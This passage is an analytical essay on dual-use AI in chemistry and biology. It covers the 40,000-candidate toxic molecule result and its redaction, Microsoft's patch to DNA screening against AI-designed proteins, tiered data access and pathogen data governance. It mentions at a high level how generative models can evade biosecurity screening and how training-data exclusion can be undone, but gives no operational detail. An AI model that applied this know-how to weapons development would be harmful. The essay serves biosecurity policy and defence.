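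The company was more careful once it had the results. Scientific American reports that the results made Ekins and Urbina uncomfortable. They wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and decided not to narrow the list down by computer or test any of the molecules on it. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop there. Once they could show a potential threat, he said, "their obligation was not to push it any further". The authors judged themselves more harshly, writing that they had "still crossed a grey moral boundary".

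Stopping limited the scientific value of the result, because nobody could tell how many of the 40,000 candidates were realistic. It was still the right choice, since the missing evidence would have been far more dangerous than the result itself.

### From the conference to the journal

The Spiez audience included officials who work on chemical weapons, so some governments could hear about the finding months before most scientists did. Ekins and Lentzos also discussed it in a King's lecture series in January 2022, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

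According to Ekins's undated *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, the authors first sent the commentary to *Science*, which rejected it at the initial screening. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it after many months and several rounds of comments. The authors had already been careful not to share too much, and the journal and its reviewers asked them to remove many of the remaining details. Ekins found it hard to give enough information without being "super vague".

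He thinks the editors probably took advice on the implications, but he doesn't say from whom. The journal thanked two reviewers by name: Gisbert Schneider, who works on computer-aided drug design, and Carina Prunkl, who works on the ethics of AI. Neither is primarily a weapons specialist. As far as outsiders can tell, the security expertise came mostly from two of the authors, Lentzos and Invernizzi. They know the subject well, but they naturally wanted the paper published, so an independent arms-control reviewer would have been a useful addition.

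This private negotiation succeeded where the US government's attempt to redact the H5N1 papers had failed, but it was an easier case. Readers don't expect a full methods section in a commentary, so the missing details left no obvious gap. Health ministries didn't need those details to watch for an outbreak, so nobody had to design a system for sharing them.

According to Ekins, the journal published the commentary too early, before the authors could arrange an embargo. An embargo would have given journalists time to prepare their stories and consult a sceptic before an agreed publication date. Instead, the authors found out that the commentary was public when blogs picked it up. The journal then made it free to read for a month to make up for its error. The authors had spent months deciding which details to print, but they had no control over when the public would see the result or who would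 be ready to explain it.

### What was public and what was not

The commentary included the finding, the two figures, the general idea behind the test and the authors' argument about it. The authors left out details of their approach but wrote that reviewers had been able to see them. They didn't say whether the reviewers had also seen the molecules. The company kept the list of molecules and the software, which it sells as a service. When Ekins wrote his account, the company had not licensed the software to anyone and ran client projects under its own control.

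After publication, people emailed the company to ask for the molecules. Ekins refused and says he would never share them. He doesn't say how many people asked or who they were. Some may have been scientists who wanted to check the claim, and others may just have been curious. A small company can't investigate strangers, so refusing everyone was sensible.

Many people also associate the commentary with the Spiez Laboratory, which had invited the talk and employed Invernizzi. But he contributed in a personal capacity, and according to a note in the commentary, its views are not necessarily those of the laboratory or the Swiss government, so its recommendations aren't Swiss policy. Urbina and Ekins declared their jobs at the company as a competing interest. Such a paper could bring attention to a company that sells AI drug discovery, but it could also scare off clients, and the authors themselves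 worried that their field's reputation would suffer.

### Why the authors published

Urbina explained the decision in an interview with The Verge, part of which appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *AI suggested 40,000 new possible chemical weapons in just six hours*. He was worried by how little effort the test had taken. Much of what the company had used was freely available, and this low barrier made the team think about publishing.

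That reason can support either publishing the commentary or withholding it. If the test was easy, a competent attacker didn't need the commentary, so publishing it gave away little. But news that something is easy can encourage people who had assumed they couldn't do it. Bostrom would call this an idea hazard, and leaving out the method doesn't reduce it.

The authors mainly wanted to reach other scientists. Many hundreds of companies use AI to design molecules, and the authors asked how many had considered misuse. They knew of no significant public discussion of it in their field. Debates about AI's effects on society had covered topics such as safety and crime, but rarely national or international security. Ekins adds that companies are under commercial pressure to prove that their AI works by making and testing the molecules it proposes, and that a company without an ethical check might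 continue where his stopped.

Lentzos was thinking about governments. She told Scientific American that the research "could form a useful springboard for policy development".

A private warning would have been safer, but it's hard to see who should have received it. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell the vendor. Here the possible recipients were several hundred companies and an unknown number of academics and students, some of whom use free tools that no company controls. Publishing some kind of warning was a reasonable way to reach them, whether or not it had to include a count of molecules.

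### What the authors proposed

The proposals in the commentary were addressed to several groups:

- Scientific societies should discuss misuse at their main conferences, and funders and review boards should ask applicants for statements on the broader impact of their work.
- Companies should agree on a code of conduct, inspired by the Hague Ethical Guidelines, under which they would train staff and secure their technology.
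- Developers should let outsiders query their models through an API and supply code and data only on request. The authors pointed to the language model GPT-3, which OpenAI had first offered through a waiting list.
- Someone should set up a hotline for reporting lapses, or people who develop toxic molecules for non-therapeutic uses.
- Universities should teach ethics to more science students and especially to computing students.

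The company promised to follow its own advice by putting restrictions or an API on any model it offered to the public. Ekins later told Scientific American that an API could steer users away from toxic results, and that a developer could limit who had access and how many molecules each person could generate at once.

Controlled access is the most concrete of these ideas. It works for software that a company still controls, as this company did. It does nothing about free tools that people have already downloaded, and the authors said misuse was easy because such tools exist. Controlled access would therefore have to start with new and better models.

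The other proposals have weaknesses too. The hotline's remit, taken literally, would include everyone who designs pesticides, since those are toxic molecules with a non-therapeutic use. It would need a much narrower definition before anyone could staff the hotline. An impact statement takes little effort to write, but a team that had never thought about misuse would probably write that it foresaw none. Ekins and Urbina say they would have done that in 2019. Ethics training might have helped them, though it takes years to reach people who are already running companies.

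Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues returned to the subject in the same journal in July 2022 with *A teachable moment for dual-use*, and in January 2023 with *AI in drug discovery: A wake-up call*. Their list of recommendations grew to ten in 2023.

### The response

The paper received wide and mostly alarmed press coverage. In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris Bassil, who was training as a doctor and scientist, lists Vice, The Verge and the Financial Times among the outlets that ran "doomsday headlines". One commentator he quotes thought it wouldn't be surprising if secret weapons projects of this kind were already under way. Ekins believes the timing made a difference, because the paper came out in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when people were already afraid of chemical attacks.

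Many retellings presented the predictions as facts. The summary from King's, Lentzos's university, refers to 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic", although nobody had tested any of them. The radio programme Radiolab called its episode *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (Nasser, 2022), although the company had not looked into how to make the molecules. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022), kept the word "potential". The entry is computer-generated, and the OECD doesn't present it as an official view.

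One of the more thoughtful pieces of coverage, a column excerpted by Giving Compass, argued that a system good enough to recognise safe drugs will necessarily be good at recognising dangerous ones. If so, developers can't remove the harmful ability and keep the useful one, and have to rely on controlling access or on barriers outside the software. Other scientists were raising similar concerns. Stanford University's AI institute lists a comment from the same month, *The Perils of Machine Learning in Designing New Chemicals and Materials* (Shankar and Zare, 2022).

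The authors briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which later wrote the US rules on hazardous biology. In August 2022, Ekins and Lentzos discussed why governments need to act earlier on machine-learning software, in a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022).

The commentary's effect on policy is much harder to show. The review *Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences* cites it when describing the risks, then lists later government actions. In 2023, 15 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, and an executive order by President Biden required developers to notify the government before launching very large models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order would not have covered the software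 in this case, which works with chemicals and needs far less computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A US Department of Homeland Security report to President Biden, made public in June 2024, is closer to what the authors had asked for. According to GZERO Media, it recommended legal protection for people who report vulnerabilities to the government and new guidelines for handling sensitive scientific data. These recommendations resemble the paper's proposals for a hotline and for supplying data on request, but others had been making similar suggestions for years.

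The commentary has more clearly influenced teaching and scholarship. Writers on research ethics now cite it alongside the H5N1 experiments as a standard example of dual-use research of concern. The commentary fits the US definition of that term poorly, because a list of untested predictions would need far more than "little or no modification" before anyone could misuse it.

### Whether the result showed a real danger

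Chris von Csefalvay made the fullest criticism in *A different shade of grey* (2022), a post on his website. He accepts that people can misuse such software and praises the authors for discussing the ethics of their work. But he calls the result "trivial genius", because practically everyone who designs drugs by computer already knew it was possible. He considers the likelihood that an AI-designed chemical agent will ever pose more than a theoretical threat "very, very low".

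Part of his argument is that software that estimates toxicity captures little of how a substance behaves. Von Csefalvay notes that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was practical and affordable to make. Drug companies know these limits from experience, since many candidates look excellent on a screen and then fail. Bassil adds that if AI alone hasn't produced miracle cures, it probably won't produce apocalyptic poisons soon either.

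The comparison with drugs is useful but inexact. Many drug candidates fail because they harm patients, but an attacker wouldn't reject a compound for that reason, so we can't infer the failure rate of weapons from that of drugs.

Von Csefalvay's point about weapons is stronger. A weapon needs more than toxicity, and somebody also has to produce, store and deliver it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Von Csefalvay also sees no need for new nerve agents when the known ones are lethal enough. This is persuasive for a state that already has the expertise, and a group without it would struggle with a new substance at least as much as with a known one.

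The lawyer Paul Rosenzweig, a former US homeland security official, disagreed about the difficulty of production. In *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Rosenzweig, 2022), he concedes that making a new molecule isn't trivial but argues that the drug industry does it all the time. He sees "no reason—none at all" to think it would be less feasible for toxins. That is too confident, because the drug industry has trained chemists, equipment and legal suppliers, and an illicit project may not have all of these. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University told Scientific American, more modestly, that a quick way of generating many candidates could speed up the process even if most of the difficulties remain.

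Some people questioned the value of a result that nobody had tested in a laboratory. Ekins replied that part of the output matched what chemists already knew, which the team took as validation and as a reason to stop. He stressed that the work was "incredibly preliminary". The match is evidence that the software was doing something meaningful, but it can't show that the unfamiliar candidates would behave as predicted.

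The team and its critics agree on more than the headlines suggested, including that the computation was easy. In the commentary, the team acknowledged that making toxic substances still takes some expertise, and that it had not checked whether anyone could make the molecules. The two sides disagree about how much the computer step contributes to a weapons project, which the test wasn't designed to measure. The answer may change, because the critics in 2022 were judging software that only proposed structures, not the AI planning tools that the OPCW's advisers later warned about.

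Critics also worried that the paper would prompt regulation. Von Csefalvay feared that alarming stories would lead to rules that slow legitimate research without stopping a determined state, since controlled APIs and ethics lectures wouldn't deter one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley likewise thought it might be premature to regulate before anybody had shown that the technology made weapons development easier. The heavy regulation they feared didn't arrive, at least in the United States, where the July 2026 policy places almost no restrictions on purely computational biology research.

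### Awareness and its limits

Most of these critics thought the authors had exaggerated the danger. Sam Weiss Evans, who studies how governments deal with security risks in science, thought they had drawn too small a lesson from it. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, spring 2022), he begins with the commentary and points out that the developers thought about misuse only because they happened to be invited to a security conference, when they already had a finished product. He wants developers to be prompted to consider misuse at the start of the design process.

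Evans doesn't think better training and oversight can achieve this alone. The researchers meant well, he writes, but they worked in a system that treats only a small part of science as a security matter. Officials spend most of their effort on research they already know might be dangerous, so new concerns are most likely to arise where nobody is looking. Scientists have little reason to look either, because their careers depend on measures of productivity that don't account for how others might use the work.

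Evans therefore wants to change what institutions reward and whom they consult. Funders could put security and social-science experts on the panels that review grant proposals, as a US Department of Energy genome institute had begun to do. The US military research agency DARPA already had advisory groups on ethics and dual use that helped program managers shape their funding calls. Evans still values education, and he praises a student competition in synthetic biology that trains 6,000 people a year to consider the social context of their projects. But he starts from the position that all research is dual use, and he wants security to be part of every stage of it.

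If all research is dual use, as Evans holds, the label no longer helps reviewers with limited time decide what to examine first. Evans would answer, fairly, that he wants curiosity, not more forms, but funders find forms much easier to audit. His diagnosis is still better than the commentary's, because a conference that invites a few dozen speakers every two years can't reach many hundreds of companies, while a funder that asked one good question about misuse could reach every applicant. NIH grants had supported this company's software, so a funder had a chance to ask.

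Later writers have taken a similar view. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) treats responsibility as shared between researchers and the institutions that organise, govern and reward their work. It also warns that people sometimes use "dual use" as a moral accusation, which makes scientists keep quiet. Ekins and Urbina described their own naivety in print, and if they had mainly been blamed for it, the next company would have had a good reason to say nothing. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) reports that scholars agree everyone involved has some responsibility, and asks whether current safeguards are enough.

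The paper's proposals partly meet Evans's objection. Training students and holding discussions at conferences are meant to raise awareness, but controlled access changes what people can do, and impact statements change what they must write down, whether or not they are thinking about misuse. These institutional proposals deserved more attention than the wake-up call, which got most of the headlines.

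### Whether the withholding achieved anything

Withholding the list of molecules probably had some effect, since people asked for it and didn't get it. The list was the most specific part of the result, and honest readers lost little without it because the argument about misuse doesn't depend on any particular molecule. Most of the candidates could have been useless, so the benefit may have been small, but the authors had no safe way to find out.

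It is less clear that withholding the method helped. Urbina thought that a person with the right skills could build something similar fairly quickly, and von Csefalvay agreed. If they are right, the missing details would not have stopped an expert, and might only have delayed a less experienced person who needed instructions. Even that delay would have some value, because by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, detailed instructions help less experienced people most. Urbina and his co-authors acknowledged the limits of withholding information, writing that they could easily erase the molecules, "but we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them".

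Redaction could not protect the general idea, because the commentary was meant to convey it. Publicity then spread the idea far beyond its intended audience of scientists. The authors could have reduced this effect by leaving out the figure of 40,000, which made headlines almost everywhere. The figure is weak evidence of danger, because a program can produce a long list of poor candidates as easily as a short one. Saying that the software had quickly proposed many plausible toxic molecules would have supported the same recommendations. But it might have attracted far less notice, including from the White House, and the authors may reasonably have thought the number was worth the risk.

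Withholding also made the scientific dispute harder to settle. Critics said that virtually all the molecules were probably useless in practice, and the authors couldn't answer without releasing or extending the hazardous part of the work. A few vetted chemists could have examined a sample in confidence and published only a rough judgement of how realistic it was. No such check has been made public. Even a confidential check would have needed care, because a reviewer who identified the most realistic candidates would have created a shorter and more dangerous list.

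Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the commentary. That is weak evidence that the redactions worked, since the critics would have predicted the same outcome if the authors had printed everything. The authors still had good reason to redact, because doing so had very little downside and they couldn't know in 2022 which side was right.

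## Publishing part of a result

Sean Ekins and his co-authors withheld their list of molecules from everyone, including any chemist who wanted to check the claim. Researchers can take less drastic steps, such as omitting details, waiting until somebody has fixed the weakness they found, or showing sensitive material only to vetted readers. Developers of a biological AI model can also leave hazardous data out of its training, or keep the model on their own computers and let people use it as a service.

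### Omitting details and waiting for a fix

Omitting details takes almost no effort, but it prevents other scientists from repeating the work. It protects best when the missing part is expensive to recreate. Carter and Butchello (2026) apply this reasoning to models in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Withholding only the weights works if likely misusers cannot afford the training. Publishing the code gives away much less if the training data are private.

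Delaying publication makes sense when someone can fix the problem in the meantime, as software vendors usually can. AI developers often have no fix to wait for. No patch could stop people from misusing text generated by GPT-2, so OpenAI released the larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse.

During any delay, someone else may find the same weakness while most defenders know nothing about it. The danger grows with the length of the delay and the number of people who have the tools to find the weakness. This is a good reason for immediately telling the people who can fix the problem, even if everyone else has to wait.

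### How Microsoft disclosed a weakness in DNA screening

On 2 October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann, its chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and colleagues from several other organisations. They had found and helped fix a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. They worked entirely on computers and made no proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

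Horvitz and Wittmann found the weakness in autumn 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Suppliers were among the first they told, because they needed the companies to test their own systems. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes direct talks with the chief executives and chief scientists of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Horvitz and Wittmann also showed a draft to a few trusted contacts, some in government. In *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, Horvitz recalls that Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, brought the paper to the workshop and advised him not to distribute it.

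The team still had to recruit people to help with the repair, and each recruit added to the risk of a leak. Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, asked whom they could safely tell. They decided that anyone able to reproduce the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to join them. If someone was already in the room, Beal said, there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". The test is sensible for secrecy, since such a person learns little that they couldn't work out themselves. But it doesn't show whether the person is trustworthy, so the team must also have relied on reputation.

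Wittmann says in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. The team then had to check that the patch worked more generally. Around July 2024 it informed the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which now has more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, and pointed them to the updated software. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz says the confidential work on the repair took ten months. He also calls the whole study a two-year confidential project, but the team posted a preprint in December 2024, so in the second year it was mainly protecting details.

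DNA screening suits this kind of delay because there are few suppliers and they can update their software centrally. The obvious risk was that someone else would make the same discovery in the meantime, since the team had used tools that anyone could download. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. If he is right, the ten-month delay put the public in little danger. Publishing earlier might not have been very dangerous either, but the team couldn't have known that so few people would try.

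The team took far longer to decide what to publish than to make the repair. According to Wittmann, they wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to include. The government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts they consulted gave contradictory advice. Alexanian, a co-author, recalls that some people opposed ever sharing such information, while others thought it was necessary for building defences.

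The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Peer reviewers also asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. The team had to resolve the conflict between verification and safety that journal editors had left open in their 2003 statement.

### Vetting readers

The October 2025 paper contains much that the preprint had left out, and the team moved the most sensitive material to a controlled-access archive run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, explained in the Microsoft Research podcast how the co-authors chose what to restrict. They asked what harm they feared from each kind of data, and whether publishing the data would make that harm easier to cause than it already was. Asking this let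 them publish a good deal more openly. They sorted the remaining data and code into three tiers by potential hazard.

A scientist who wants restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Alexanian says reviewers start from the view that most people should be able to get access, and look for reasons to exclude someone. The team based the process on the checks that DNA suppliers make on their customers. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why they have none. IBBIS gives anyone it rejects its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree.

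Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and vetting permanently. Horvitz took the idea from a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. IBBIS can release material openly once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer do this work.

*Science* accepted this arrangement instead of requiring all the data and code to be public. To Horvitz's knowledge, it was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. Valda Vinson, one of the editors he credits, had said journals lacked a general solution. A single paper with a wealthy sponsor doesn't provide one, but it gives authors a design to copy and editors a precedent.

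Microsoft had an easier task than the officials who failed to arrange limited distribution of the H5N1 papers in 2012. It had plenty of time and money, and it could give the files to a private organisation instead of a federal agency. Other teams will usually have less time and money. Wittmann and Alexanian both hope the next team will be much faster because it can start from this example.

Vetting people who ask for the withheld material harms replication less than withholding it from everyone, but anyone who wants to repeat the full study now depends on IBBIS. A critic would have to apply to an organisation whose technical lead co-wrote the paper and whose archive Microsoft pays for. There is no sign that IBBIS would turn a critic away, and it helps that IBBIS gives reasons for its decisions. Letting applicants appeal to someone outside the project would help more. IBBIS could also publish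 how many people apply, how many it refuses and how long applicants wait.

If an approved reader passes on a file, the signed agreement gives IBBIS grounds for complaint but doesn't bring the file back. The restrictions will also lose value as other people discover the same things with newer tools. Diggans pointed out in the podcast that the study's tools were already two years old, and he would like someone to repeat the study every six months. IBBIS should probably review its tiers about as often, because material that any competent newcomer could recreate no longer justifies the paperwork.

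### When reviewers disagree

Diggans had described an earlier stage of this process to the National Academies workshop in April 2025. Reviewers of the first report held widely different opinions, depending on their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious tended to have outsized influence, because the authors removed information until every reviewer was satisfied.

This procedure gives each reviewer a veto over details, which can make a paper more cautious than any single reviewer asked for. If ten reviewers each object to a different paragraph, the paper loses all ten, although nine of the ten reviewers thought each one was harmless. The paper may then be too vague for a journal to accept.

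The disagreement was hard to settle with evidence because, as Diggans noted, nobody can make hazardous designs in a laboratory just to test whether a reviewer's fear is justified. He asked for a shared vocabulary, agreed categories of information hazard and a structured way to argue about them, so that people "don't talk past each other".

EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that builds protein models, had a much easier time. Nick Sofroniew told the same workshop that the outside experts who assessed its ESM3 model agreed fairly readily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. Asking a precise question is a good idea, but the experts may have agreed partly because this one excluded the risks that people disagree about most.

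Tiered access is another way to address a cautious reviewer's concerns. A reviewer who would otherwise insist on deleting a dataset may accept putting it behind a vetting process, and a colleague who wants it available can accept that too. This may be one reason the final version of the Microsoft paper includes so much detail that was missing from the preprint.

### Leaving data out of a model

EvolutionaryScale also reduced the hazard of ESM3 before releasing it by leaving millions of viral sequences out of the training data, including some from pathogens that the US government regulates most strictly. This approach is appealing because it doesn't require vetting users. The developer can worry less about letting people download a model that has never learned about dangerous viruses.

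Excluding data from training weakens a model in the intended area. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and the model then performed poorly on tests involving human viruses.

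People disagree about how much this limits useful science. The introduction to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, says such models keep their desirable abilities. Sofroniew, whose company excluded the sequences, said ESM3 kept most of its usefulness but became worse at some tasks, and that the change reduced its scientific value for people who study viruses or develop vaccines. Both descriptions can be true, since a chemist designing an industrial enzyme loses almost nothing. But vaccine developers are among the people best placed to defend against a biological attack, so their loss matters for security as well as for science. Sofroniew said the company would keep weighing whether to include the excluded sequences in future models.

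Further training can also partly undo exclusion. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on the missing kind of data and found that it regained some ability. A developer who releases the weights can't prevent others from trying this, so exclusion protects an open-weight model only to the extent that the missing data are hard to get.

Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues relied partly on data exclusion as a safeguard when they used the Evo family of models to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Their 2025 preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, explains that the models' original training data had left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. The team also worked with a well-studied bacteriophage that doesn't infect people. These precautions sensibly limited what this team was likely to make, but did little to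 limit what another team might do after reading the paper. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for a layered system of defence now that scientists have used AI to produce new viruses. Data exclusion is better suited to being one of those layers than to being the only defence.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

If public data can undo an exclusion, the next option is to control the data. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council considered restricting access to pathogen genomes and decided against it. Russo, in *NRC wants genome data unfettered*, quotes the committee's chair, the microbiologist Stanley Falkow, as saying there was "much more to be gained" from free exchange than from restriction or registration. Researchers in 2004 had to interpret such data largely by themselves. A model can now find patterns across millions of sequences, which is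 a good reason to reopen the question, although the benefits of free exchange are still as large.

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in *Science* that February. The name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond. An overlapping group set out the levels in more detail in the paper on pathogen data:

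- BDL-0 contains all biological data that the other levels don't cover, which is the vast majority. It carries no restrictions.
- BDL-1 contains data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Providers would manage access, keep logs and limit how much each user can retrieve.
- BDL-2 contains data about certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the range of species they infect. Users would also need an accredited identity.
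- BDL-3 contains data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment. Providers would have to approve each use.
- BDL-4 contains data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with traits more dangerous than those of known natural strains. Users would have to pass screening beforehand.

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and could take away only results that had passed a check. Medical researchers in England already study patient records this way through a platform called OpenSAFELY. The arrangement is harder for AI, because training a large model needs much more computing power. Users also couldn't freely take away a model trained on hazardous data, because its weights would contain some of what it learned.

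The controls would apply only to newly created data. As Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains, nobody can withdraw high-risk data once it is on the open web, so restricting old datasets would mostly inconvenience honest users. The Cognitive Revolution estimates that the controls would affect about 1% of data. Rediscovery is less of a problem for data than for methods or code, because another laboratory can rewrite a program in weeks but would have to repeat expensive experiments to recreate a dataset.

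The main scientific uncertainty is whether the levels restrict the right data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most worrying abilities come from functional data, which link a virus's genetic sequence to its behaviour. They acknowledge that some models do well with sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this proved generally true. Jaime Yassif of NTI also says it is unclear whether controls can focus on human pathogens or must cover much more of biology. The proposal's best feature is that most biologists would never notice it, and a broader scheme would lose that advantage.

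Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, they endorsed data controls in connection with the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting. The five levels, they say, are a later attempt to design those controls. Some of the researchers may therefore favour controls in principle but think BDL-1 too strict.

A University of Virginia academic raised a more practical objection in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research on the virus might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but an expert panel would have had to decide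 this in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread. A better rule might suspend the restrictions automatically when a health authority reports an outbreak of a new virus, and let the panel reimpose them for particular datasets. This would release some hazardous data, but delaying vaccines could easily do more harm.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write rules specific enough that scientists don't have to guess. Researchers would classify their data before collecting any. Committees would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and appeals respond to complaints that the NIH committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months and that their refusals are hard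 to challenge. Unlike most American research oversight, the rules would also bind private companies. The plan would need a new law, and other countries would have to adopt similar rules, since datasets can easily cross borders. If Congress is slow, Bloomfield and colleagues want NIH to start with its own grant holders.

### Offering a model as a service

A developer can also control access to the finished model. Carter and Butchello, writing for NTI in January 2026, sort biological AI tools into four risk levels. They recommend stricter checks for people who want the full model (code, data and weights) than for people who only query it through an API.

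| Risk level | Example | Who gets the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A design model for one virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
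| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

An "identifiable, legitimate" user passes a check of their email address or phone number and has a link to a relevant institution or group. The developer might establish a reason for access by holding a video call or checking an identity document, and by confirming that the person belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would also check funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. People who receive a model at level 3 or 4 would have to agree not to pass it on.

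The recommendations are looser for an API because the developer can still watch for unusual query patterns, or close the service if the risk proves greater than expected. Google DeepMind uses a similar arrangement for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

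Carter and Butchello's most persuasive argument is that an API can also make a model available to more people. A biologist who lacks the computers to run a downloaded model, or the skill to install it, can get answers from a well-designed website. API-only access mostly disadvantages other model developers, who want to take the model apart, test it thoroughly or build on it. Some services let users train the model further on their own data, and Carter and Butchello want developers to treat peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for fuller access. Even so, a scientist who can only send queries has to trust that the developer hasn't changed the model since the paper came out.

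Choosing the risk level is the hardest step. The framework lists misuse scenarios and some factors that should raise the level, such as new experimental data or an ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, but it provides no test with a definite threshold. Carter and Butchello would prefer developers to assess the risk with biosecurity experts, but they recognise that many developers have no access to such experts. A developer who wants wide use and many citations has an incentive to choose level 1 or 2, and no one is obliged to check that choice.

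### Costs, fairness and developers who don't take part

Every option that involves vetting needs somebody to do it, year after year. One of Carter and Butchello's case studies describes a small international organisation, closely resembling IBBIS, that expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to pay lawyers for data agreements and advice on export controls. Academic laboratories, which build many of these models, are in a worse position because their staff leave and their grants end. Yassif told the National Academies workshop that such schemes would be expensive and that governments would have to help pay. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access for its own platform of data and AI tools. A funder can spread the expense over many projects, so vetting by funders is probably more realistic than asking each laboratory to run its own checks.

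Money won't solve the problem of motivation. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the same Virginia academic draws on experience of promotion and tenure committees, which took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement. Most still wouldn't give similar credit for a managed-access release. A young scientist who restricts a model therefore does extra work and may get less credit for it. Journals and funders that require open data add to the pressure. Carter and Butchello's interviewees said they had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold.

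Vetting tends to favour applicants from well-known institutions, so several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to make the judgement instead of an automated check. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for their own staff, much as banks must know their customers. This would reduce the work for model developers, but it would make independent researchers and small organisations more dependent on finding an institution to sponsor them.

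Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. Carter and Butchello report a worry that foreign researchers would avoid a platform run by the US government. One interviewee thought scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were studying. A private or international host would reassure some of them, provided it protected its records of who requested what as carefully as it protected the models.

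The developers who most need a second opinion can avoid these schemes. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that many people who build biological AI tools "don't care about publications" and post their models online. A journal can't ask them for a tiered archive, and they need nobody's permission to upload the weights. Gitter favours openness by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs, and he wants developers to consider much earlier whether a project is worth doing. His default is right for most models, since few pose a serious risk. For the exceptions, someone has to raise the question before the model is finished, because the developer can publish it immediately afterwards.

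## Checks before publication for biological AI models

A funder could ask about misuse when it reads the proposal for a biological AI model, and the team's university or company can usually require a review before the model goes online. Code hosts, preprint servers and journals become involved later, when the model is finished and strangers may already be downloading it.

### From the grant application to the download

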